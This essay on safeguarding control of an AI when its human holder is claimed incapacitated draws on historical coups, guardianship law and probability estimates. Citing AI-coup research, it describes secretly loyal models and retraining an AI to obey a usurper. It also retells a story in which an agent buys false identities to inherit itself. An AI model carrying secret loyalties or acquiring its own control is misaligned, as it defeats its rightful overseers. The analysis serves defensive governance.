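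Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, demanded that his government's leaders be allowed to meet Gorbachev, that international doctors examine Gorbachev within three days, and that he return to work if he was healthy. The Los Angeles Times' *Boris Yeltsin’s Demands* lists these conditions along with the withdrawal of troops. Tens of thousands of people came out against the coup, the army would not go further, and the plotters gave up on 21 August, before any doctors had to travel. Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, observes that the plotters hastened the collapse of the union they were trying to save.

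Much of the detail comes from Gorbachev, who had a reputation to defend. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Yanayev and another plotter claimed before their trial that he had played a part in the coup behind the scenes. Even if that were true, he was not ill, and an aide who spoke to him by telephone on 18 August also described him as healthy.

### What the three seizures have in common

| | Ludwig II, 1886 | Bourguiba, 1987 | Gorbachev, 1991 |
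|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimant** | Prime minister and the king's uncle | Prime minister | Vice president, pressed by the head of the KGB and others |
| **Certificate** | Four psychiatrists | Seven doctors | None published |
| **Examination for the purpose** | Only after his arrest | None | None |
| **Who gained** | The uncle, as regent | Prime minister, as president | Vice president and his allies, for three days |
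| **Truth of the claim** | Probably true, but disputed | Partly true | False |

In all three cases the claimants had something to gain, controlled the medical evidence, kept the leader away from anyone who might contradict them, and moved quickly. Having something to gain and moving quickly count less against a claim than the other two features. Deputies and relatives are usually the first to notice a real illness, and they often stand to gain from it. People also move quickly in a real emergency.

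Isolation and controlled evidence are much better warning signs. If a holder has really had a stroke, the people reporting it lose little by letting her sister and an independent doctor see her, and they gain a witness, whereas a single visit would expose a false claim. Keeping visitors out therefore makes more sense if the claim is false. Ludwig is a partial exception, since he had shut himself away years before anyone tried to depose him, so it matters whether the holder or the claimant is keeping visitors out. It also matters who is responsible when a holder stops calling, because a rival can block her check-ins.

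Bourguiba's case is perhaps the most instructive for an AI project because the claim of incapacity had some basis but was not an honest medical finding. He may have been unfit to govern, but that did not mean Ben Ali should govern for the next 23 years. The easiest way to take over from an AI's holder is to wait until she is really declining, then use a true report of her condition to settle who replaces her. Accurate doctors cannot prevent this, so the holder has to choose her replacement separately, while she is well.

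These three cases can't show how common false claims of incapacity are, because they are famous for the attempt to take power. Historians rarely write about a deputy who accurately reported a leader's stroke and handed the job back within a month.

### How much a claim of incapacity proves

Suppose a holder has a 2% chance each year of becoming incapable, and somebody reports it 90% of the time. Suppose also that rivals falsely claim she is incapable in 2% of the years when she is capable. These figures are guesses, but they show how much depends on who checks the claim.

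In 10,000 such years, people would report 180 of the 200 real incapacities. In the other 9,800 years, rivals would make 196 false claims. A bare claim would be true in 180 cases out of 376, or about 48%. That is higher than the 2% assumed before any claim and passes the 10% threshold for pausing the AI in the warehouse example, but it falls short of the 90% needed to give someone the power to retrain it.

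Suppose a panel of doctors then examines the holder. If the panel confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, it will confirm 171 true claims and about 10 false ones, so a confirmed claim is true about 95% of the time. If a rival has captured the panel and it confirms 60% of false claims, it will confirm the same 171 true claims but about 118 false ones. The captured panel's certificate looks exactly like the honest panel's, but a claim it confirms is true only about 59% of the time, which is just 11 percentage points higher than for a claim no panel has examined.

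The staff will rarely know whether the panel of doctors is honest or has been captured by a rival. For a confirmed claim to be at least 90% likely to be true, the panel can confirm no more than about 19 of the 196 false claims, or roughly one in ten. If the chance of capture is more than about 9%, the panel's expected error rate, averaged over both possibilities, exceeds that limit. One good reason to suspect the doctors is therefore enough to rule out a transfer of authority, even if they are probably honest.

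The 59% is also too high if rivals can respond to the panel's weakness. An honest panel discourages false claims as well as rejecting them, but a rival who knows he has captured the doctors will make more, because each is more likely to succeed. If false claims rose from 2% to 6% of able years, the captured panel would confirm about 353 of them, and only about a third of confirmed claims would be true.

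Adding members to a captured panel doesn't help much if the same rival chooses them, but a separate examination by an independent panel does. If an independent panel with the honest error rates examined the holder after the captured panel had confirmed the claim, and agreed with it, the probability that the holder is incapacitated would rise from 59% to about 97%.

### What advanced AI changes

The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 had the KGB and the defence ministry on their side but failed because too many people refused to cooperate. Gorbachev's bodyguards stayed at their posts, soldiers disobeyed orders, and crowds stood in front of the tanks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced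 them, fewer people could stop a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate, and strikes would lose much of their force.

A false claim of incapacity is an especially convenient way to use such systems. Yanayev's decree had little effect until people decided to obey it. If the guards at the villa had been machines that took orders from whoever was legally president, and their software had accepted the decree, they would have had no colleagues to consult and would not have doubted Yanayev when his hands trembled on television. An AI company's deputy may now need several engineers to retrain a model, and any of them could ask to see the holder first. If AI systems did the engineering, the deputy might need only the holder's key.

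The second change is that a usurper might need to hold power only briefly. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders could stay in control indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. The Soviet plotters held Moscow for three days before their coup failed. Three days might be enough for a deputy to retrain an AI to reject the person who previously had authority over it.

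A deputy who gains authority over an AI by falsely claiming that its holder is incapacitated might even give that authority back, after making the AI secretly loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues describe secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve its proper purpose while covertly advancing one person's interests. A chief executive could have AI systems build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. The deputy could do the same during a brief false incapacity, then apologise, return the holder's key and let her believe that she was in charge again. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and that their security measures hold even against senior executives. A holder who returns from a disputed absence would need such an audit before she could trust the AI.

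A false finding of incapacity does more harm if whoever gains control from it can keep it. If the harm rises from nine times that of a missed incapacity to 99 times, the formula for when to transfer authority requires a 99% probability of incapacity instead of 90%, and the honest panel's 95% is no longer enough. A second panel whose mistakes were independent of the first's would raise the probability to about 99.7%, but independence is hard to guarantee when both panels read the same medical records.

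*AI-Enabled Coups* makes an argument about future systems and does not test its central claim by experiment. Its scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, far beyond what existed when the paper appeared in April 2025. Some also require governments or armies to deploy such AI widely. The paper does not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. Taking control from the holder at a single company requires less. Her deputy could do it without defeating an army, given access to the training system and enough time alone with it.

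Davidson and colleagues also count the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup. The holder may therefore be the danger, and her colleagues may be tempted to call her unfit because that is quicker than proving misconduct. A separate procedure for misconduct would be better, because using the medical one teaches everyone in the project that they can win an argument with a diagnosis.

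### When an inner circle rules in the holder's name

One response to false claims of incapacity is to make incapacity extremely hard to establish. This protects an able holder from her rivals, but it also protects anyone quietly governing on behalf of a disabled one, as Woodrow Wilson's wife, doctor and secretary did.

In the example, the honest panel misses 29 of the 200 real incapacities, 20 because nobody reports them and nine because it rejects true claims. Suppose the holder insists on a stricter panel that confirms only 1% of false claims but only 60% of true ones. About 98% of the claims it confirms are true. But it confirms only 108 of the 200 real incapacities, and in the other 92, a holder who can't correct the AI stays in charge of it.

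The people who benefit from the holder's silence may also be the only ones who could report it. If they report just 20% of real incapacities, there will be 40 true claims for every 196 false ones. A claim with no other support is then true about 17% of the time, and even the honest panel can raise this only to about 80%, which is too low for a transfer. When a protective inner circle hides most real cases, an accurate report from anyone else looks like one more false claim by a rival.

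The court of Ludwig II of Bavaria shows how a few people can come to control access to a ruler without anyone planning it. As Ludwig withdrew, he had hardly any contact with his cabinet and gave official business to his hairdresser and a valet. A minister who received an order through the hairdresser would have had trouble finding out whether the king had given it. If the person who can correct an AI communicates only through one assistant, her engineers have the same trouble confirming her orders, even if the assistant is honest.

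It is therefore reasonable to require strong evidence before giving someone else lasting control, but the same standard should not apply to asking questions. Anyone on the staff with even fairly weak evidence should be able to ask for an examination without risking the answer that Gerster received.

### Claims that past orders were void

A claimant can also argue afterwards that the holder was already unfit when she gave an order, or that her assistants gave it without her. If people accept either claim, he can undo her decisions even though he didn't remove her while she was in charge.

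The 2025 dispute over Joe Biden's autopen, a machine that reproduces his signature in ink, involves both possibilities. In March President Donald Trump claimed that pardons granted by Biden, his predecessor, were void because aides had signed them by autopen without Biden's knowledge. In June Trump ordered an investigation into whether aides had used the machine to conceal a decline in Biden's mental abilities. Biden answered that he had made the decisions himself. In a July interview he said that for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria rather than each name.

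In October, Republicans on the House oversight committee published a report accusing Biden's aides of hiding his decline. They argued that actions with no record of his personal approval should count as void. The committee's Democrats replied that the aides who testified had said Biden authorised the decisions. Trump and the aides both had an interest in the answer, since he wanted to cancel the pardons and they were defending their own conduct.

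In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix his signature, for instance by autopen, as long as the president has made the decision. An autopen signature therefore doesn't show whether Biden made the decision. His mental capacity is a separate question, because a confused president can sign his name by hand. Evidence of general decline, such as his poor performance in a televised debate in June 2024, would not establish that he failed to understand a particular pardon when it was issued.

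The dispute matters most for pardons because a later president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, whoever signed them, but normally can't take back pardons. Similarly, the lawful successor to an AI's holder could usually replace her old instructions with new ones, so he wouldn't need to prove that she was unfit when she gave them. He would need to void an instruction only if it limited him, for example by naming a different successor or forbidding him to retrain the AI alone. A later claim that she was unfit when she made the succession plan therefore deserves particular suspicion.

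Doctors can make such claims easier by saying that an illness began before it was diagnosed, as one did by at least three years in the case over the sale of the Clippers. To protect her plan, the holder could have an independent doctor assess her on the day she signs it and record her explaining it in her own words. She could do the same for any later order that can't be reversed. For routine orders, it would be enough to presume them valid and allow a short period, perhaps 30 days, for challenges. Without a deadline, everything the AI had done since the earliest alleged symptom would remain open to dispute.

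### Testing the safeguards

#### Claimants who cannot inherit

The simplest safeguard against a claimant who stands to gain is to bar anyone who makes a claim from becoming the stand-in or permanent successor. This would have stopped Ben Ali from acting alone. Removing the motive can do more good than improving the panel of doctors. In the numerical example, if the rule cut false claims to a tenth, a bare claim would be true about 90% of the time instead of 48%, and a claim confirmed by even the captured panel would be true about 94% of the time.

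But the rule would have done less in Moscow. Kryuchkov, who organised the plot, was not next in line, and he had to talk a reluctant vice president into taking the job. Lutz could not become king or regent either, but he could expect to remain prime minister. People can gain when authority changes hands, even if they don't inherit it themselves. The rule should therefore also cover anyone the stand-in could promote or pay, though it will still miss private bargains.

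It also discourages honest reports, because the deputy who works with the holder every day has the most to lose by making one. If the share of real incapacities that are reported fell from 90% to 60%, a bare claim would be true about 86% of the time, which is still a great improvement, but 80 of the 200 real cases would go unreported. A deputy should be free to tell someone who cannot inherit, such as the holder's lawyer, what he has seen, and let her decide whether to make the claim.

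#### Examiners named in advance

Choosing the examiners beforehand prevents a rival from searching for doctors who agree with him, but the chosen examiners may still give in to him. Bourguiba's own doctor signed the certificate, while Gorbachev's, confined in the same villa as his patient, wrote down the truth. A doctor's earlier relationship with the leader evidently doesn't predict what the doctor will do under pressure.

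A rival can also use a published list to choose whom to bribe. If the plan names three doctors and two can outvote the third, a rival who bribes two is certain to win. If it names nine and a lawyer draws three by lot only after someone makes a claim, the same two bribes give him a majority only about 8% of the time. The examiners should also have to see the holder in person and write separate reports before they talk to each other. If Bavaria had followed that rule, the four psychiatrists might have reached the same diagnosis, but with much better evidence.

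#### Direct access to the holder

Yeltsin's demand for a meeting and a foreign medical examination was the best test anyone proposed in the three cases. It would have exposed the false claim about Gorbachev within minutes. In Tunisia and Bavaria, it might have confirmed that something was wrong and so strengthened the claimants' case.

Whoever has custody of the leader can refuse to let her be examined. A plan should therefore provide that a claim of incapacity fails if the people making it prevent the holder's lawyer and examiners from seeing her alone. The AI should still pause in the meantime. A refusal by the holder herself is harder to interpret, because she may be confused, like Ludwig, or just dislike doctors.

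The rule also makes it less useful for a claimant to harm the holder. Gorbachev feared that his captors would damage his health to make their announcement true. If a claimant has had the holder in his custody, outsiders should investigate how she became ill before anyone he favours takes over, even if her incapacity is now real.

#### Publicity

The Soviet press conference damaged the plotters because they had to give an account that journalists could question. They had no diagnosis, and viewers noticed Yanayev's shaking hands. Ben Ali also announced his takeover to the whole country, by radio, but only after he had the certificate, the office and the army. Publicity is most useful while somebody can still refuse to go along with the claim.

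A claim that the person who holds the key to an AI is incapacitated should be announced before the system accepts a new holder. Publishing the holder's medical records would be unnecessary and cruel, and even a rumour might do a company serious harm. A short notice to her family, the board and a regulator would be enough, stating who made the claim, who will examine her and when. If she is well, she or someone who has just seen her can then object before the deputy receives a key.

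## What a stand-in may do and how a recovered holder returns

A deputy shouldn't receive every power the holder had, even if he is honest and she really is incapacitated, because she may recover. The warehouse owner could give her deputy up to five powers over her AI, which differ mainly in how much she could undo when she came back.

### Five powers over the AI

| Power | What the deputy might do with it | What the owner can undo on her return |
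|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI | Halt all ordering | Almost everything, though she can't recover the lost days |
| Keep it running on existing tasks | Let it go on restocking shelves | Most things, but uncorrected mistakes build up |
| Give it new instructions | Have it open another warehouse | The instruction, but not contracts it has already signed |
| Retrain it | Improve its sales forecasts | The training, but only if someone kept an untouched copy of the old weights |
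| Change whom it obeys | Make himself its principal | Perhaps nothing, because the AI no longer accepts her orders |

The ranking depends partly on what the AI does. If it keeps vaccines cold, stopping it may do more permanent harm than leaving it running. But retraining the AI and changing whom it obeys are the most dangerous powers in almost any business, because the owner may come back to an AI that ignores her.

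Retraining can have this effect by accident. Suppose the deputy only wants better forecasts and retrains the AI on records from the months of the owner's illness. Every instruction in those records came from him, so the AI might learn to treat him as the person in charge. He might not notice, because it would still obey him.

Agency law would also limit what a deputy could read into a vague appointment. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* cites the rule that an agent has actual authority only for acts he reasonably believes his principal has consented to. If the owner had told her deputy to keep the warehouses running, he could reasonably buy new shelves, but he could hardly believe she had agreed to let him replace her as the AI's principal.

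### Harry's attempts to exclude Prince

In two of Harms's stories about Cora, one principal tries to remove the other. Prince has made his friend Harry a second principal. In "Authority Conflict", Harry waits until Prince is asleep and tells Cora to obey only Harry. She refuses, because Prince would consider this a mistake, and after the change she would no longer want him to be able to correct it. She will stop listening to Prince only if he agrees and understands the consequences.

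In "Shutdown Conflict", Harry orders Cora into a coma so he can change her mind himself. She shouts to wake Prince, warns him that Harry is attempting a coup, and asks Harry whether he is sure. Harry tells her to shut up and go into the coma. She obeys and leaves the two men to settle the matter.

A rival like Harry therefore doesn't need Cora's consent to become her only principal. He can order her to shut down and then alter her while she is inactive. Her only defence is to shout, which is useless if Prince is unconscious in hospital. Harms concedes that in reality Harry would probably have a physical switch and wouldn't need to risk waking Prince, and says that corrigibility is not a general solution to conflicts between principals.

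Cora should still accept the shutdown, because otherwise a faulty AI could refuse any shutdown by claiming to suspect a coup. In another story, Harms has Cora stop without protest because her reluctance might come from a flaw in her reasoning. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to accept a legitimate stop order even when it is confident in its reasoning.

A better solution is to make the shutdown useless to a rival. The deputy's key could stop the AI but leave the computers that store its weights locked until two other people used their own keys. Any shutdown could also automatically notify the owner's lawyer and sister. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. It describes as unsolved the problem of building agents that accept legitimate authority but resist misuse. Until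 somebody solves it, the locks should not depend on the AI's judgement of who is legitimate.

The AI should also have no part in choosing its next principal. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's speculative story, the law requires every AI agent to have a human owner and a human heir. One agent buys false identity documents, pays people to pass the biometric checks and names the imaginary person as its heir. When its owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself. Although this is fiction, a similar trick would work against any plan that checked only whether the successor's documents were valid, so somebody should also meet the successor in person.

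### What a regent may not do

British law already withholds one power of this kind from a stand-in. The *Regency Act 1937* lets a regent exercise nearly all the powers of the Crown, but not assent to a bill that changes the order of succession. Without this limit, a regent who was the uncle of a sick king's young children could help Parliament disinherit them. If one of those children comes of age during the regency, that child immediately replaces the uncle as regent.

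An AI's holder could copy this rule by giving her deputy every power he needs except the power to change whom the AI obeys. This limit matters more for an AI than for a monarchy. A regent could not change the succession alone, because Parliament would have to pass the bill first, but a deputy with the right keys might be able to change whom the AI obeys in an afternoon. A court could also treat a regent's unlawful assent as void, but a ruling would not reverse an AI's training. The holder therefore has to withhold the keys as well as the legal right.

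The *Regency Act 1937* also makes an incapacitated monarch's adult husband or wife the guardian responsible for the monarch's care, unless Parliament decides otherwise, while the regent administers most of the monarch's property. A holder could similarly put her sister in charge of who visits her in hospital, so that the deputy who runs the AI can't isolate her.

The original bill had weaker protection against conflicts of interest, since it apparently let the would-be regent join in declaring the monarch incapable. According to the Auckland Star's *Amendment Made in New Regency Bill* (1937), the Home Secretary denied that anything was suspicious about the bill but offered to remove the would-be regent from the list of people who could make the declaration, reducing it from six to five. The House of Commons agreed to the amended clause.

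A monarch who is abroad, or ill but not incapacitated, can delegate chosen functions to Counsellors of State, who are the monarch's spouse and the next four eligible people in line. They act jointly, can't create peers, and can dissolve Parliament only on the monarch's express instructions. British law thus gives a stand-in fewer powers when the monarch can still answer questions. Similarly, an AI's owner who has broken her leg could let two colleagues run its daily work but require them to phone her about anything permanent.

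### For and against a caretaker

A caretaker is a stand-in whose actions the holder can easily reverse. He may stop the AI, keep it on existing tasks and restore an earlier version, but not retrain it. Because he can do little lasting damage, a plan can appoint him on fairly weak evidence that the holder cannot act, and a holder who is beginning to feel ill has less reason to hide it.

The AI may develop a fault while people depend on it. Stopping it or restoring last month's version will often be enough. But if last month's version has the same fault and a hospital needs the system running, retraining may be the only fix. The plan should then allow retraining as an exception, with more people involved.

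A deputy may also argue that a competitor will overtake the company unless he can improve the AI at once. This may be true, but he can say it at any time and outsiders will struggle to check it. He could retrain a copy and leave the original locked away, so that the owner can choose between them when she returns. The copy should stay in testing until others approve its use, since the owner can delete it but can't undo what it has done.

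A caretaker's powers need to grow with time because the owner may be ill for years. If she spends two years in a coma, her AI will probably become obsolete, and an old fault may become more harmful as conditions change. A Kansas statute handles a missing person's estate in a similar way. Administration can begin, but normally nobody may make the final distribution until three years after the date of presumptive death. Likewise, a caretaker might be allowed to give the AI new instructions after two weeks and retrain a copy after six months, but never to make himself its principal.

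Requiring several people to approve a dangerous step protects the owner, but it may also block a necessary step. Suppose a panel of three people outside the company decides whether to approve any retraining. Each has a 10% chance of having been bribed and a separate 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. If all three must agree, bribery alone has only a 0.1% chance of securing approval, but there is a 27% chance that at least one of them is out of reach. If any two are enough, both risks are about 3%. For most businesses, two out of three is the better choice, provided the same rival can't easily approach them all.

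Expiry dates help because they force the deputy to justify keeping his powers. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an AI agent cut off from its principal should lose its authority when its credential expires or when it has gone too long without contact. Other systems in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. The owner could apply the same idea to her deputy by having his powers lapse after, for example, 30 days unless a doctor examined her again. If he wouldn't let the doctor in, he would keep only the power to stop the AI. Computers outside the AI have to enforce the expiry date, because a deputy who could retrain the AI might otherwise teach it to ignore the date.

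### Who has to prove recovery

Under American guardianship law, it can be hard to regain authority after losing it. In *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, Wood and Pogach (2018) cite a study of four states that found only 275 cases of ending a guardianship in three years. They caution that data are scarce, and many people under guardianship have conditions that do not improve. But some guardians oppose restoring their ward's rights for financial reasons, and only twelve states guaranteed the ward a lawyer at the time.

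In one case that Wood and Pogach describe, a woman in her mid-thirties had a medical crisis and couldn't consent to life-saving treatment, so a court made a relative her guardian to consent for her. The guardianship was necessary in the emergency, but it continued after she survived and moved to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian wouldn't help plan the move. She had to go back to court to recover her rights.

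Under a uniform act that Wood and Pogach recommend as a model, a person seeking to end a guardianship needs only enough evidence to support a finding of recovery if nobody rebuts it. Anyone who objects must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that the guardianship is still needed. When they wrote, two states followed this approach. Of the others they counted, seven set the standard of proof at more likely than not, and eight set it at clear and convincing evidence.

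The choice of rule matters most when doctors are unsure whether the holder has recovered. The law sets no number for "clear and convincing" evidence, but suppose a court treats it as 75% certainty. If the evidence makes it 40% likely that she has recovered, she stays excluded under a rule that requires her to show that recovery is more likely than not. She returns under the uniform act, because her deputy can show only a 60% chance that she is still incapable, which is less than the 75% required. If recovery is 60% likely, she returns under both rules, but not under one that requires clear and convincing evidence from her.

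States also differ in what the objector has to prove. Oregon requires a guardian who objects to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is still incapacitated, according to OregonLaws' *ORS 125.090 Termination of proceedings*. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* also require the objector to show that the grounds for a guardian still exist, but don't mention the higher standard. Under the statute published by the Hawaii Legislature, the test is whether continuing the guardianship is in the person's best interest. That test would suit an AI's holder poorly, because her deputy could concede that she had recovered and still argue that she was happier and richer with him in charge.

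The *Regency Act 1937* is stricter than the US Constitution's Twenty-Fifth Amendment. A regency ends only when three of the five people listed in the Act declare that the monarch has recovered, so a healthy monarch stays out of power if they do nothing. Under the Amendment, a president who declares himself well returns to power unless officials act within a few days to keep him out.

For an AI, the holder could regain her powers in stages. She should be able to stop the AI as soon as she can authenticate herself, without proving that she has recovered. She could give new instructions after one examination, unless her deputy proved that she was still incapable. Before retraining the AI, she should have to prove her recovery by a more demanding test. The delay this causes is tolerable if the deputy can't retrain the AI either.

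While the holder and her stand-in dispute her recovery, either should be able to stop the AI, but neither should be able to change whom it obeys. Harms has Cora follow a similar rule when Harry tells her to mass-produce a new drug and Prince forbids it. She checks that they really disagree, then obeys Prince because building a drug factory would have a larger effect than refusing. Choosing the order with less impact works less well when one person wants to stop a hospital system and the other wants to keep it running. For such cases, the holder should list in her plan the tasks that must continue during a dispute.

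### Orders given while the holder was away

If a recovered holder could cancel everything her stand-in did, suppliers would be reluctant to deal with him, because she could later refuse to pay for goods he had ordered. When Britain prepared a regency for George III in 1811, the bill recorded in Hansard gave legal force to acts the regent performed in the king's name, as long as they were within the powers it granted him. An AI's plan could use the same test. The stand-in's orders within his powers would remain valid until the holder changed them, and any order beyond them would be void from the start.

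English law makes a similar compromise when a person whom a court has presumed dead turns out to be alive. In an example from the official notes to the *Presumption of Death Act 2013*, someone acquires a rented property because of a declaration of death and has to give it up a year later, but can keep the year's rent. The Act also lets the court require trustees to insure against such claims.

The returning owner could reasonably accept this rule for the profits from a month's sales. She should not accept the Act's protection for buyers in good faith if her deputy has sold a copy of the AI's weights. A house can have only one owner at a time, but a buyer who keeps a copy of the weights can go on running an AI that the returning owner cannot correct. Giving the deputy no access to the weights is much safer than relying on getting them back.

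The AI needs to keep its own record of instructions, labeling each with the name of the person who gave it and the power that person was using. When the owner returned, she could then review her deputy's instructions as a group and keep the good ones.

### Returning after a declaration of death

Constantin Reliu, a 63-year-old Romanian, came home after working as a cook in Turkey for more than 20 years and found that his wife had registered him as dead. When he appeared before a court in Vaslui in 2018, it refused to overturn the death certificate because he had applied too late, according to Euronews' *Court rejects Romanian man's claim that he is alive* (2018).

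A judge in Ohio reached the same result in 2013. Donald Miller had disappeared in the 1980s, and a court declared him dead in 1994. The judge agreed that Miller was sitting in the courtroom and seemed healthy, but told him "You're still deceased as far as the law is concerned," because state law allowed only three years to change a death ruling (Star-Advertiser, *Ohio judge tells man he’s still legally dead*, 2013).

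A time limit makes sense for reclaiming property, because heirs eventually need to know that they can spend their inheritance, but not for establishing that someone is alive. Other American statutes separate these two matters better. Arizona Legislature's *14-3412. Formal testacy proceedings; effect of order; vacation* lets an "alleged decedent" who is not dead recover whatever the estate's administrator still holds. She can also recover property from people who have received it, but only as far as that is fair in the circumstances. California Public Law's *Probate Code section 12408* has similar rules, but it also deducts the administrator's costs and bars claims against recipients five years after they received the property.

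A holder who returns after being declared dead should always be able to re-establish her identity, but she needn't always regain her authority. If she has been gone for six months, it is reasonable to restore her authority once she has passed the test for recovery. But after ten years, her successor may have retrained the AI many times, and she may know less about it than anyone on the staff. A plan could set a limit of five years, after which the successor stays in charge unless he obtained the post by fraud.

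Preventing a wrongful transfer is easier than reversing one. In Hu and Fangting's story, several independent witnesses must confirm an owner's death, and she then has time to cancel the transfer by proving she is alive before it takes effect. The delay would protect an owner at sea if the notice could reach her, but not one held by kidnappers. Hu and Fangting also point out that automatic inheritance could encourage murder, since the heir receives control of the AI as soon as its owner dies. The owner can weaken that motive by having the AI pause at her death until an investigator has ruled out the heir's involvement.

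### An invented case: forty days after a stroke

The following case is an illustration. The events, the two rules and all the figures are invented.

Suppose the warehouse owner has a stroke. Under a lenient rule, one doctor's certificate of permanent incapacity gives her deputy all five powers, and she must prove her recovery by clear and convincing evidence to return. Under a strict rule, the deputy may only stop the AI or leave it on routine work until two doctors agree that she is permanently incapable or 180 days have passed. She returns as soon as one of those doctors finds that she has recovered.

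| Day | What happens | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | She misses a second check-in. Her lawyer sends her sister to the house, and an ambulance takes her to hospital. | The AI pauses large orders and new contracts but keeps restocking shelves. | The same |
| 5 | She can't speak. The deputy claims that she is permanently incapable. | He looks for a doctor. | He asks the two doctors she named. |
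| 9 | One doctor says she can't understand questions and won't recover. Another says she nods correctly to simple questions and that it is too early to tell. | He uses the first doctor's certificate, takes over and ends the pause. | The doctors disagree, so the pause continues. |
| 15 | Engineers find that faulty forecasts are wasting fresh food. | He retrains the AI the next day, which fixes the fault. | Nobody may retrain it. |
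| 20 | A competitor cuts its prices. | He makes himself the AI's principal so that it can respond faster. | He can't respond. |
| 40 | She recovers her speech and asks to see the AI's records. | The AI rejects her request. | A doctor examines her. |
| 42 | She is well enough to follow a report and explain her choices. | She hires a lawyer to prove it in court. | She resumes control, ends the pause and has the fault fixed. |

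Suppose the pause costs $20,000 a day and the faulty forecasts cost $5,000 a day. Under the lenient rule, seven days of pause and one day of faulty forecasts cost $145,000. Under the strict rule, 40 days of pause and 27 days of faulty forecasts cost $935,000. The strict rule costs the company $790,000 more, even if the deputy is completely honest.

Under the lenient rule, however, the owner loses her AI. Even if she wins in court, she needs her deputy's cooperation or an untouched copy of the old weights to get it back. If one deputy in ten would take an AI in this way, the strict rule is worth its extra cost when losing the AI would do more than $7.9 million of harm. A chain of warehouses might be worth less than that. Losing an AI that could threaten people outside the company could do far more harm, and not only to the owner.

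If she never recovers and the doctors go on disagreeing, however, the strict rule would keep the AI paused until day 180, at a cost of about $4.4 million including the wasted food, while the lenient rule would still cost $145,000. Both rules also mishandle the doctors' disagreement. When two equally reliable doctors contradict each other, their reports cancel out, and the staff know no more about her chances than before. Yet under the lenient rule the staff would ignore the more hopeful doctor, and under the strict rule they would change nothing for months because they were uncertain.

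Neither rule involves asking the owner herself. On day 9 she could answer simple questions correctly by nodding, so two helpers could have checked that she understood what a pause meant and then asked her whether to keep the AI paused. She might then have kept the power to stop the AI throughout her illness, even though she could not speak until more than four weeks after day 9.

Joint approval would have avoided most of the cost of the strict rule. Suppose that from day 14 the deputy, the lawyer and an outside engineer could together restart the large orders for one week at a time and restore an earlier version of the AI, but not retrain it. The pause would have lasted 12 days. If an earlier version made sound forecasts, the waste would have lasted one day and the total cost would have been $245,000. On day 42 the owner would have returned to an AI that still obeyed her. If every earlier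 version had the same fault, the waste would have continued until her return and added $130,000, but the total would still have been much lower than under the strict rule.
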